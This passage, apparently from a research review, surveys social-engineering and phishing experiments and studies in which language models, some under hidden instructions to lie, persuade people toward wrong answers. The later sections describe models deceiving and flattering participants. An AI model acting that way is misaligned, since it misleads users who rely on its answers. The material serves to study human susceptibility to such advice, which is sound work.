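The office-key experiment had more participants than the telephone study. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2015), 31 "offenders" visited 118 Twente employees in their offices and asked for their keys. Of the employees who had received no warning, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who had. These percentages fit 45 of 72 unwarned employees and 17 of 46 warned employees. The gap of about 25 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, although its true size could be anywhere from roughly 8 to 43 points.

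Half the visitors also claimed authority, which had no significant effect. This is some evidence against the view that an assistant's answers persuade because of their authority. But a sample of 118 could easily miss a modest effect, and a stranger who arrives with a confident explanation may already seem to be on official business. A plausible story might therefore account for most of the compliance, with a claim of authority adding little. *Physical location of smart key activators*, on a related Twente experiment, describes a script in which the visitor introduced a problem, offered a solution and asked for the key, following the same sequence as the spam call. In that experiment, 58.6% of 116 employees complied. This should not count as independent confirmation of the 59% in Bullée's thesis, because the thesis seems, judging by the numbers, to include the same people.

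In a third experiment, Bullée sent 593 employees a phishing email asking for personal details. The generic version persuaded 19.3% of its recipients to comply, while the version that opened with the recipient's name persuaded 28.9%. A name is easy to find and proves almost nothing about the sender, yet including it raised compliance by about half. The University of Twente also reports that staff with less than four years' service were more likely to fall for the emails, whereas age and sex alone made no difference in any of the three experiments.

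An assistant tailors its answers much more closely than this, repeating the folder name, partner firm and error message from the engineer's question. These details make the answer seem to fit the situation, but they show only that the model processed the question.

### Calls from a fake help desk

Organisations often hire testers to stage attacks on them, but few publish both the results and the method. The US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration published both in *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005). In December 2004, its auditors phoned 100 employees of the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, and posed as help desk staff who needed assistance with a network problem. They asked each employee to give a username and temporarily change their password to one the auditor suggested. Thirty-five did both. In a similar test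 in August 2001, 71 of 100 had agreed to change their password.

The improvement did not last. When the inspector general repeated the test in 2007, 61 of 102 employees complied, including managers and a contractor, according to CBS News' *Official*. The Journal of Accountancy says only eight of the 102 reported the call as suspicious, so most of the 41 who refused did not report it.

The agency held a computer security awareness week that ended on 3 December 2004, shortly before or during that year's calls. The low figure may therefore reflect a recent reminder, as at Twente, though the inspector general did not test this. The auditors also chose the 100 people by judgement instead of at random, so some of the change between years could come from whom they chose.

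The employees had various reasons for complying. Some did not know the rules or had never heard of such attacks, and some were glad to help once the caller mentioned the help desk. Others were having network trouble, which made the call seem genuine. Some looked for the caller's name in the agency's address book, failed to find it and changed their password anyway. Others hesitated until their managers told them to go ahead. After the auditors revealed the test, some admitted they had known that they should not share a password.

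These answers are evidence against the idea that people comply only when they are fooled. The employees who searched the address book did a sensible check, got the right result and ignored it. An engineer might likewise catch an error in AI advice and fail to act on it. The employees who had network trouble were in a position somewhat like the engineer's, because the caller offered help with a real problem.

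*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) describes a much larger experiment that used recordings instead of live callers. The researchers sent automated calls to 3,000 work numbers at Arizona State University, asking for the last four digits of each person's Social Security number. They tested ten versions of the call on 300 numbers each. In the main comparison, calls posing as a made-up campus payroll department apparently tricked people at 39 of 600 numbers, compared with 3 of 600 for calls posing as the tax agency. Most calls reached voicemail, so these rates understate how often people who heard the message complied.

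Many people rejected the tax calls because they knew the agency would not phone in that way. Most recipients who answered a follow-up survey already knew this, according to Arizona State University's *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019). People who receive wrong AI advice have no similar clue that something is wrong.

The campus story's advantage came almost entirely at the start of the call. Someone pressed a key to continue at about 18% of the numbers that received a campus version, compared with 5% for the tax versions. Of those who continued, 55% entered digits for the campus department and 62% for the tax agency. People who stay on the line with a supposed tax official may be unusually trusting, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. But they suggest that a familiar name mainly makes people more likely to continue the call. The employer's branding may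 likewise affect the engineer's decision to ask the assistant more than the decision to run the command.

Threats did not clearly make staged phone scams more effective in a study by Tu and colleagues. Messages about a lawsuit or withheld pay tricked people at 23 of 600 phone numbers, and messages about a refund or bonus tricked people at 19 of 600. An AI assistant seldom threatens anyone, but on this evidence, the lack of threats does not make its advice much easier to resist.

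### Nurses and telephoned orders

In the best-known staged request, an experiment the psychiatrist Charles Hofling published in 1966, a "Dr Smith" phoned 22 nurses on duty at a hospital. None of them had met him. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, Dr Smith asked each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of an unfamiliar drug, although the label set a daily maximum of 10 mg. He said he was in a hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. Hospital rules forbade telephone orders, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the pills, which were actually harmless, and were stopped by a hidden observer.

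When Hofling's team described the same situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse. As at Twente, people expected far more resistance than the staged request met, although here those asked to predict also differed from those tested in experience and workplace.

In interviews afterwards, about half of the nurses who obeyed had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The first group failed to check, as Parasuraman and Manzey would expect of busy people, while the second trusted the source, as theories of persuasion would predict. Because the same instruction produced both failures, evidence that people follow wrong AI advice for one of these reasons is not necessarily evidence against the other. A warning to read the label would have helped only the nurses who had not noticed the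 dose was too high.

A later study found much less obedience under different conditions. In 1977, Rank and Jacobson phoned 18 nurses with another overdose order, but this time the caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was a familiar one, Valium, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only two prepared to give it. JoVE's *Obedience* attributes the difference to the chance to discuss the decision with others. That may be right, but Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so their result cannot show which one mattered.

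More recent simulations fall between these extremes. In *Errors During Resuscitation* (Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues, 2017), an actor playing a senior physician ordered the wrong dose of a heart drug, given in the wrong way, during a simulated emergency with an infant. Half of the 48 teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when they challenged it poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically, and the rate varied between hospitals. In a 2022 simulation described by Simply Psychology, 38 of 59 health students directly challenged a senior anaesthetist who kept failing to insert a breathing tube. Students under a heavier mental load challenged the doctor more often.

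The effect of authority therefore depends on how someone exercises it. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) examined 21 versions of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks. Obedience varied with how directive and how legitimate the experimenter was, among other things. An employer-approved assistant has legitimacy, but it usually makes suggestions rather than giving orders, and people can refuse without worrying about annoying it. Hofling's nurses did fear annoying doctors, so their 95% obedience rate is a poor estimate of how many engineers would follow a dangerous recommendation from an assistant.

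The engineer's situation combines features of both nursing experiments. Like Rank and Jacobson's nurses, the engineer knows the source and can usually ask a colleague. But the setting the assistant recommends may be as unfamiliar as Hofling's drug, and unlike the drug, it has no label stating a maximum. The engineer may also have consulted the assistant to avoid interrupting a colleague.

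## Simulated phishing campaigns in large organisations

Staged calls and visits take a lot of work, so they usually reach each employee only once. A phishing simulation can reach the entire staff of a hospital or bank every month and record how the same person responds to different stories. Simulations therefore give the best evidence on whether falling for a deceptive request depends mainly on the person or on the content of the request. A company needs to know this if it hopes to use its phishing records to predict who will act on wrong AI advice.

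### Why a simulation needs an untrained group

To run a simulation, a security team picks a lure, sets the spam filter to let the message through and sends it on an ordinary working day. Software records who clicks the link. Anyone who clicks usually lands on a page that explains the test and gives tips for spotting the next one. Security specialists call this embedded training, and the idea is that people learn best just after a mistake.

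Companies often judge anti-phishing training by whether the click rate falls, but this can be badly misleading because some lures attract far more clicks than others. Suppose a hospital emails its staff about a new vacation policy in January and 31% click, then emails them about a stolen password in December and 2% click. The training would seem to have worked very well, but if the hospital had sent the same two emails in the opposite order, the training would seem to have made staff much more likely to click. A company can separate the effect of the training from the effect of the lures only by comparing trained staff with an untrained group that receives the same emails.

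The organisation also has to choose that group at random. Only people who click see the training page, so comparing those who have seen it with those who haven't mostly compares people who click with people who don't.

### Ten lures at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that met both conditions. UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email in each of eight months of 2023. It used ten lures, sent in four different orders.

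The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole experiment. People in the untrained group who clicked saw only an error page that did not mention phishing. Two groups saw a static page of advice, which was general for one group and about the email they had just clicked on for the other. The remaining two groups worked through questions about an email, which was a general example for one group and the email they had clicked on for the other.

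The table shows click rates for eight of the lures. The right-hand column gives the lowest and highest rates among the four trained groups.

| Lure | Untrained group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| New vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |
| New dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Speeding ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| DocuSign document | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
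| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Stolen login password | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Outlook account reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |

On average, training lowered the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. The estimated reduction in the odds of failing was 9.5%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 14%, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But failure rates for the strongest and weakest lures differed by 29 points, about 17 times the effect of training. An attacker may need only one click, and in a campaign aimed at 20,000 people, training with this effect would prevent about 340 clicks and leave about 2,400.

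The most effective phishing emails contained routine news about time off and clothing, and fooled around 30% of recipients. Emails about stolen passwords and suspended accounts, which resemble the examples in awareness courses, fooled about 2%.

The hospital's compulsory annual security course did not seem to help either. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken the course and how likely they were to fail a simulation. People who had finished it within the past month did about as well as people who were overdue. Because everyone had to take the course, there was no untrained group, so this comparison could not detect a benefit that never faded. However, earlier studies in which people took quizzes after training found that their gains disappeared within one to five months, so a permanent benefit seems unlikely.

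### Who finishes the training

More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within 10 seconds. Depending on the type of training, the software recorded no time in 37% to 51% of all visits, though browsers that block scripts may account for some of these zeros. People reached the end and clicked the button to confirm it in 24% of visits. They were no less likely to finish on a repeat visit than on a first one, so they had not simply grown tired of the training.

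Training looks much more effective among employees who finished it. Of those assigned to the interactive lessons, employees who had finished at least one were 19% less likely to fail a later simulation than those who had not. The hospital randomised who was offered a lesson, but employees could close the page without answering every question, so those who finished may have been more careful with email anyway.

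This result could occur even if the lesson taught employees nothing. Suppose careful employees fail 10% of simulations and hasty ones fail 13%, and only careful employees finish the lesson. If a fifth of the non-finishers are also careful, non-finishers fail 12.4% of simulations overall. Finishers then fail 19% less often than non-finishers.

Ho and colleagues give a reason to think that the interactive lesson taught people something. If people who finished it did better only because they were more careful, people who finished the static training should also have done better than those who closed it, but they did not. This is reasonable evidence, but finishing the static page took only a scroll and a click, while finishing the interactive lesson meant answering every question. Finishing the interactive lesson may therefore select much more strongly for careful people.

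Comparing the randomised groups doesn't show whether finishing interactive training reduces failures. Averaged across the ten lures, the four trained groups' failure rates were within about 0.3 percentage points of each other, so offering interactive training had no visible advantage over offering static training. But people finished only about a fifth of the interactive lessons, so even a real 19% benefit from finishing them would barely change a group's average. To measure that benefit, an organisation would have to get a randomly chosen group to finish the lessons.

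### Warnings, reminders and job type

Embedded training produced worse results than no training in an earlier experiment of similar size. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022) worked with a company whose business includes logistics, finance and transport. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. It randomly assigned half of them to see a training page, which they did not have to read, after falling for an email.

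The half assigned to training clicked 3,593 times and the untrained half 3,087 times. The trained half also took more dangerous actions, such as entering a password or enabling macros in an attachment (2,730 against 2,155). One possible explanation is that the training page made people feel protected. In a survey after the experiment, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. But this is weak evidence, because only 151 people completed the survey and some of them had never seen the page.

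The company also tested warnings at the top of suspicious emails. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times. An equally large group clicked 1,427 times when shown a short warning, and a third group clicked 1,289 times when the warning listed reasons for suspicion. The extra detail made no significant difference. Both warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds, far more than any training page in these experiments, perhaps because employees didn't have to remember a lesson and recognise that it applied. However, the test favoured the warnings because they never appeared on legitimate emails. In normal use, a filter would sometimes flag a genuine invoice, and employees would learn that some warnings are false.

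Ho and colleagues describe a smaller follow-up by Lain and others in which training slightly reduced later failures, but employees who received only emails warning of consequences for failing again did just as well. Most of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists. That would also explain how a page that people close within seconds could have a small effect, and it fits the result at Twente, where a leaflet seemed to help briefly.

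In the 15-month experiment, Lain and colleagues also divided employees into office workers who used computers for many purposes, people who seldom used one, and people who used one daily but mostly for a single program, such as staff at a shop's till. The single-program users fell for the most phishing emails, and the other two groups did not differ significantly. Spending more time on a computer therefore doesn't seem to protect employees. This may be because single-program users have to deal with email as part of the job but get little practice in judging it, whereas people who rarely receive email may be warier of it.

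Employees aged 18 and 19 were the most likely to click, and those in their fifties did worse than those in their twenties or over 60. Women and men did not differ once the analysis took their jobs into account. Some earlier studies had found women more susceptible, but in this company women held most of the single-program jobs, so ignoring job type could have made its effect look like an effect of gender.

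### Which persuasion cues work

Researchers have also asked whether some of Cialdini's persuasion principles work better than others by email. Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018) analysed nine simulations sent to about 62,000 public-sector employees. Emails that invoked authority or urgency were more effective, and authority had the stronger effect. The emails also differed in their stories, so the effect of the cue is hard to separate from the effect of the story.

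A simulation at a multinational bank came closer to isolating the effect of the cue. In October 2017, the bank sent more than 56,000 employees in 20 countries an email offering 95% off restaurant meals, and randomly varied the persuasion techniques it used. The click rate was 14.6% when the email said that over a hundred colleagues had already used the discount (social proof), 12.0% when it came from a "Chief Officer" who expected staff to take part (authority), and 7.8% when it said that only the first 200 people could register (scarcity). Adding authority or scarcity to the social-proof email did not raise its click rate.

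Social proof worked best, followed by authority, at least when the bait was a discounted dinner. The bank tested only one wording of each cue, and its authority cue used an invented Chief Officer whom no one at the bank had heard of. An order from a manager the employee knew might have worked much better. Scarcity may have done badly because rushing people to claim an implausible discount is a familiar scam.

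*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) found no meaningful link at 20 European companies between failing a simulated phishing test and the email's use of authority or urgency. Appeals to helpfulness and messages that seemed to come from inside the company were somewhat more strongly correlated with failure. But the strongest correlation was only 0.07, so the cue accounted for about half of one percent of the variation in who failed. The 13,000 deliveries also used only 31 emails, which differed in many other ways, so they give much less information about the cues than their number suggests.

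These results, along with the office-key experiment, in which a claim of authority made no significant difference, make it hard to rank the principles. A cue's effect seems to depend on the story around it and on how often employees have seen it abused.

### How well a lure fits the job

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed the Phish Scale to help organisations judge how hard a phishing email is to detect, so that they don't credit staff training for good results on an easy test. A rater first counts the visible signs of fraud, such as spelling mistakes, a generic greeting or a link that doesn't match the supposed sender. An email with fewer signs is harder to detect.

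The rater then scores premise alignment, or how well the lure fits the recipients' work and expectations. The score goes up if the email imitates a real workplace process, matters to the recipient's job, fits other events at the time, or makes the recipient worry about the consequences of ignoring it. It goes down if the organisation has recently warned or trained people about that kind of message. The emails that are hardest to detect have few signs of fraud and high premise alignment.

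Premise alignment helps explain the click rates. The most successful email in the study by Tóth and colleagues said that a named person had mentioned the recipient in Jira, a program for tracking team work. It fooled 36% of recipients, though only two of the 30 groups received it. A DHL delivery notice was sent to one group and fooled nobody. At San Diego, the speeding ticket email had nothing to do with most people's jobs, but it threatened a growing fine, and about 19% clicked.

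Some differences are harder to explain. The San Diego emails about vacation policy and benefits enrolment both imitated routine human resources messages, but the vacation email fooled four times as many people. Someone who already knows the click rates could easily find a reason, perhaps that enrolment happens only at a set time of year. The scale is therefore most useful when raters score an email before they send it.

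An assistant's answer about the insurer's shared folder would score very high on premise alignment, because the engineer supplied the premise.

### Results more favourable to training

The study by Tóth and colleagues is the most encouraging recent evidence for training. It followed more than 1,300 employees through 2024. Anyone who failed a simulation had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. This requirement addresses the objection that people ignore voluntary training. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

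Mandatory training may have caused part of that drop, but there was no untrained group for comparison. The emails also changed during the year, and their failure rates ranged from zero to 36%, so a slightly easier set in the autumn could have halved the rate even if employees had learned nothing. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who failed once did not fail again, which they credit to the immediate feedback. But 64.5% of all employees never failed, and people who had already failed had fewer test emails left, so most of them would probably not have failed again even if the course had taught them nothing. According to Ho and colleagues, the follow-up by Lain and others found that making training mandatory did not make it more effective.

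A Norwegian hospital tried to influence staff before a simulated phishing test instead of after it. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a message meant to make staff uncomfortable about any gap between their beliefs about security and their behaviour. Researchers included the message in a questionnaire for a randomly chosen half of the staff, and the hospital's employees later received a simulated phishing email. Of the 32 people who had answered the questionnaire with the message, 14 clicked (44%), compared with 22 of the 34 who had answered it without the message (65%). With groups this small, the true effect on the click rate could be anything from a slight increase to a reduction of more than 40 percentage points, so the result justifies a larger trial but not a new policy.

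The randomised evidence on embedded training therefore ranges from some harm to a small benefit. An earlier randomised experiment by Caputo and others found no significant difference over three rounds. Studies that report large benefits mostly lacked a randomly assigned untrained group or took place in laboratories, where volunteers sometimes spent 15 minutes on the material. Good training may still work when people do it, but training as employers usually deliver it prevents few clicks.

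### The lure or the person

Some people click more often than others. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns that a large university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Of the people who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked.

Employees who click once may be more likely to click again because they were more susceptible all along, or because clicking and seeing a friendly training page itself makes another click more likely. Using two statistical methods, Hydari and colleagues estimate that the experience adds between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points to the chance of clicking next time. They conclude that most repeat clicking comes from lasting differences between employees. That conclusion holds at the low end of their range, where those differences account for nearly 90% of the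 unadjusted effect of 11.6 points, but at the high end they account for about 40%.

Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so neither estimate shows that the page did harm. It may have prevented a larger increase. The increase was greater when the two emails were more alike, ranging from about 4 points when they shared no persuasion cues to 11 when they shared all of them. People therefore seem vulnerable to particular kinds of story as well as to phishing in general.

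The San Diego results allow a rough check on how much employees differ in their susceptibility to phishing. If everyone had received the eight most widely sent lures, and each employee had been as likely as any other to fall for a given lure, about 66% would have clicked at least once and fewer than 1% four times or more. In fact, 56% clicked at least once and 3.5% clicked four times or more, so there were clearly more repeat clickers than chance would produce. Still, people who clicked only once or twice made about two-thirds of all the clicks.

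A list of known clickers would therefore miss most future victims. At the university, roughly three-quarters of the clicks on a typical email came from people who had not clicked on the previous one. Knowing that someone clicked last time about doubles their estimated risk, whereas changing the lure from the weakest to the strongest at San Diego multiplied the risk by 17. This comparison somewhat understates the role of personal differences, because a single click is a poor measure of susceptibility and the two lures were extremes. A longer record would better identify the most susceptible people. But on this evidence, a security team would learn more from knowing which email was coming than who had clicked last time.

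Being new to an organisation is the employee characteristic most consistently linked to greater risk. At the bank, employees in their first year clicked more than anyone else, whichever version of the email they received, while managers clicked less than other staff. In the study by Tóth and colleagues, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but about a quarter of the failures. The Twente experiments also found newer staff more susceptible to phishing emails. Newcomers may not yet know what a normal message from human resources looks like, in which case the risk comes from their situation and should shrink with time.

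### What a click measures

A click is a weak measure of harm. Some malicious pages can infect a computer as soon as they open, but in many attacks the victim must also enter a password or run a file. At the university, the click rate was 12.5% across all campaigns, while 3.0% of recipients submitted credentials in the campaigns that asked for them. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, employees went on to a dangerous action after 73% of clicks. That figure is too high because the software could not record clicks when someone opened an attachment and then stopped. It also could not distinguish real passwords from fake ones.

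Not clicking is just as ambiguous. In the campaigns where the university's software tracked opens, only 35% of recipients opened the email, so many people may have passed the test because they never saw it. At the bank, more than two-thirds of employees neither clicked nor reported the message. Presumably some had recognised the fraud and others were busy, while a few may have planned to act on the message later.

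Reporting is a better sign that someone noticed the deception, and it also protects other people. Employees at the company studied by Lain and colleagues sent about 10% of their reports within five minutes of receiving the email and at least 30% within half an hour, early enough for a security team to warn other recipients. Of those who took a dangerous action and saw no training page, 6% realised their mistake and reported the email immediately. A quick report of a stolen password may still leave time to change it, whereas the engineer's command made the claims files public as soon as it ran.

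## Experiments in which language models give wrong advice

Phishing simulations record how employees respond to a stranger's story. To study wrong AI advice directly, researchers ask people questions with known answers, let a language model answer some of them wrongly, and record which answers people submit. Most of these researchers use a hidden instruction to make the model give wrong answers, but in real use an assistant can give an engineer the wrong command without being told to. A few researchers have instead found questions that a model gets wrong without such an instruction.

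### A consistently wrong advisor

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments, and registered their predictions and planned analyses before they analysed any data. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. Each question had two possible answers, and students got about half of them right. One asked whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. (It falls.)

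Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" and answered them again. The advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue for one of the two answers. In the first four conversations, a helpful advisor always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one was right half the time. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

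The table shows the share of participants who switched in the fifth conversation. Each hint was one sentence that gave an answer without explaining it.

| Participant's own answer | Form of advice | Correct answers shown | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | Conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and right | Conversation | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
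| Sure and right | Conversation | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| Sure and right | Hint | Yes | 25% | Not tested | 6% |
| Sure and right | Hint | No | 19% | Not tested | 16% |

Four wrong answers in a row reduced the unhelpful advisor's influence little, if at all, even over people who had started out right and were 95% confident on average. The 48% and 38% do not show that a bad record makes an advisor more persuasive, because the two groups had only 97 people between them. The true difference could be anywhere from about 30 points higher for the unhelpful advisor to 10 points higher for the helpful one.

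Seeing the correct answers made people much less likely to follow wrong advice, but it helped less when they were unsure. After seeing the advisor get the first four questions wrong, 61% of unsure people still took its answer to the fifth.

People who never saw the correct answers noticed some of the errors. In the third experiment, when the advisor disagreed with them in one of the first four conversations, they accepted 81% of its right answers but only 48% of its wrong ones. Yet by the fifth conversation, those who had dealt with the unhelpful advisor were no more resistant than anyone else. They seem to have rejected particular answers without concluding that the advisor was unreliable. Similarly, some of the tax employees in the 2004 telephone test failed to find the caller in the address book but changed their passwords anyway.

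The advisor also did not have to earn people's trust first. In the fourth experiment, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation. After four correct answers, the figure was 90%, an increase that could be due to chance.

### Persuasion or a learned signal

In the table, a bad record took 46 points from the conversational advisor when people saw the correct answers, but only 19 from the bare hint. This seems to contradict the idea that people simply learned how reliable the advisor was, because its record should then have mattered equally in both cases.

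But the hint started from a much lower base. A fairer comparison uses odds, meaning the number of people who switched divided by the number who did not. On these percentages, a good record rather than a bad one multiplied the odds of switching by about eight for conversations and about five for hints, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Jones and colleagues looked at changes in confidence, the record mattered more in conversation, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The evidence for simple learning is therefore reasonable but not conclusive.

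After a conversation, 42% of people switched, compared with only 17% after a hint, although both recommended the same wrong answers and had equally good or bad records. Learning cannot explain this difference, so what the model wrote evidently mattered, as a caller's story does in pretexting.

It is less clear which parts of the conversation persuaded participants. When the model flattered the participant in its opening message, its odds of success were about two and a half times as high. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so this difference may partly reflect the model flattering participants who already seemed agreeable. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, flattered people in only 8% of its conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and it was still very persuasive. Models were less likely to succeed when they appealed to authority, although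 this link disappeared once the researchers took other tactics into account. A model may cite an authority mainly when someone is already resisting.

The fourth experiment also compared the model with human advisors. Participants ended up with the advisor's answer after 83% of conversations with the model and 65% of conversations with another person. These figures measure agreement, not reported trust, and they include conversations in which the advisor supported the participant's existing answer. Among participants who disagreed with their advisor in the first conversation, the gap was wider, with 83% switching to the model's answer and 50% to a person's.

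The human advisors were ordinary volunteers with no special knowledge of the questions. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when they were arguing for the right answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. The result shows only that a well-informed model can persuade people better than an ill-informed stranger, so Dana might still believe someone from her own help desk over a chatbot.

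Participants weren't told whether their advisor was a human or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to the model guessed that it was an AI. A helpful record increased the model's influence more than it increased the human advisors'. In the final conversation, the model persuaded 90% of people after a helpful record and 55% after a mixed one, while human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%. If people were only learning how reliable a signal was, a good record should have helped the human advisors as much as the model. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect machines to behave more consistently, or that the human advisors' poor explanations undid the benefit of having been right.

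### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of relying on intuition or careful thought. They contrast it with offloading, such as using a calculator, where people hand over one step but still direct the reasoning. Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that people who surrender adopt the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred".

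In their three experiments, 1,372 participants answered reworded questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each question or ignore it. Hidden prompts made GPT-4o give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

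In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with one got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. Having the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

Summaries of this work give two figures for how often people followed the wrong answers, about 73% and about 80%. Both are correct. The 79.8% comes from the first experiment alone, while the 73.2% pools all three experiments, including a group that earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. Both figures count only the questions on which people opened the chat, as Shaw explained for the higher one in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on 53% of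 the questions for which it had a wrong answer, so they followed the wrong answer on about 42% of all such questions.

Even this overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all questions. If the chatbot had no effect when people left it closed, the whole loss came from the 53% of questions for which they opened it, a drop of about 27 points on those questions. On that assumption, people followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they saw, but would have answered correctly without the chatbot in only about 27 of those cases.

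People with the chatbot got about 51% of the questions right overall, including those where it gave wrong answers, compared with 46% for people without it. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when a system is better than its user.

The term "surrender" implies that people stopped thinking, but the experiments measured only how often they ended up with the chatbot's errors. Anyone who opened the chat and then submitted its wrong answer counted as having surrendered, including people who studied the explanation and found it convincing, and people who had already thought of the same answer.

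### Time pressure, payment and feedback

Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds for each question. The limit reduced accuracy with and without the chatbot, and people who rejected a wrong answer from the chatbot were less likely to find the right one. But participants with the limit did not open the chat more often (50% of questions, compared with 54% without a limit) or follow its wrong answers more often (72%, compared with 75%). Automation researchers would expect people to rely more on an aid when they are busy, which is similar to being short of time.

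An analysis of all three experiments found weak evidence (p = 0.044) that time pressure shifted participants from successfully correcting a wrong answer towards following it. The experiment therefore gives the attention account little support, but it isn't strong evidence against that account either, because a countdown on a single puzzle is different from several competing tasks.

Payment and feedback had a clearer effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also accepted slightly more of the correct answers (92%, compared with 88%), so they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

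However, there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice. On a question with no chatbot available, 64.2% of the paid group and 42.4% of the unpaid group answered correctly. When the chatbot was wrong, the figures were 45.5% and 30.7%, a drop of about 19 points for the paid group and 12 for the unpaid group. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance. Payment and feedback seem to have improved people's reasoning in general, so there were also more correct answers that wrong advice could turn into errors.

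### Which people follow wrong answers

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of who would follow the chatbot. In the combined data from Shaw and Nave, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher had more than four times the odds of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it. But participants rated their trust after answering the questions, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

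In the combined data, people with a high need for cognition or high fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were better at correcting wrong answers. In the time-pressure experiment alone, neither trait predicted who followed the chatbot. Fluid intelligence also helps people solve these puzzles without assistance. It may offer much less protection when the answer depends on a fact that people can't work out by reasoning, such as the name of a database setting.

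Jones and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about general susceptibility to persuasion. For each standard deviation increase in score, the model succeeded about 4 percentage points more often. Need for cognition, one of the questionnaire's ten parts, accounted for most of this effect. It was the only part that still predicted changes in confidence after correction for multiple tests, and it fell just short of significance for switching answers. If a general weakness for persuasion explained why people follow both con artists and models, the other parts should have predicted more. This result counts slightly against the idea that phishing records will identify the people most exposed to wrong AI advice.

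Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account better than Levine's. But only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the experiments provide little evidence about real experts.

People were less likely to be misled when they were sure of a particular answer. Among people who had the right answer, the model changed the minds of an estimated 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident.

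### What the hidden instructions change

Jones and colleagues gave the model instructions that read much like a brief for a pretexting call. They include "You are authorised to lie directly to the user", and tell the model to build rapport and never change its answer. Shaw and Nave also fixed their chatbot's answers in advance, but describe it only as presenting each answer confidently with a short explanation. That is closer to an ordinary mistake, although a real assistant's errors will not always match the user's first guess.

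Participants couldn't tell whether the errors were deliberate. In the first experiment, those who had the unhelpful advisor rated the chance that it had made honest errors at 5.7 on a seven-point scale, and the chance that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9.

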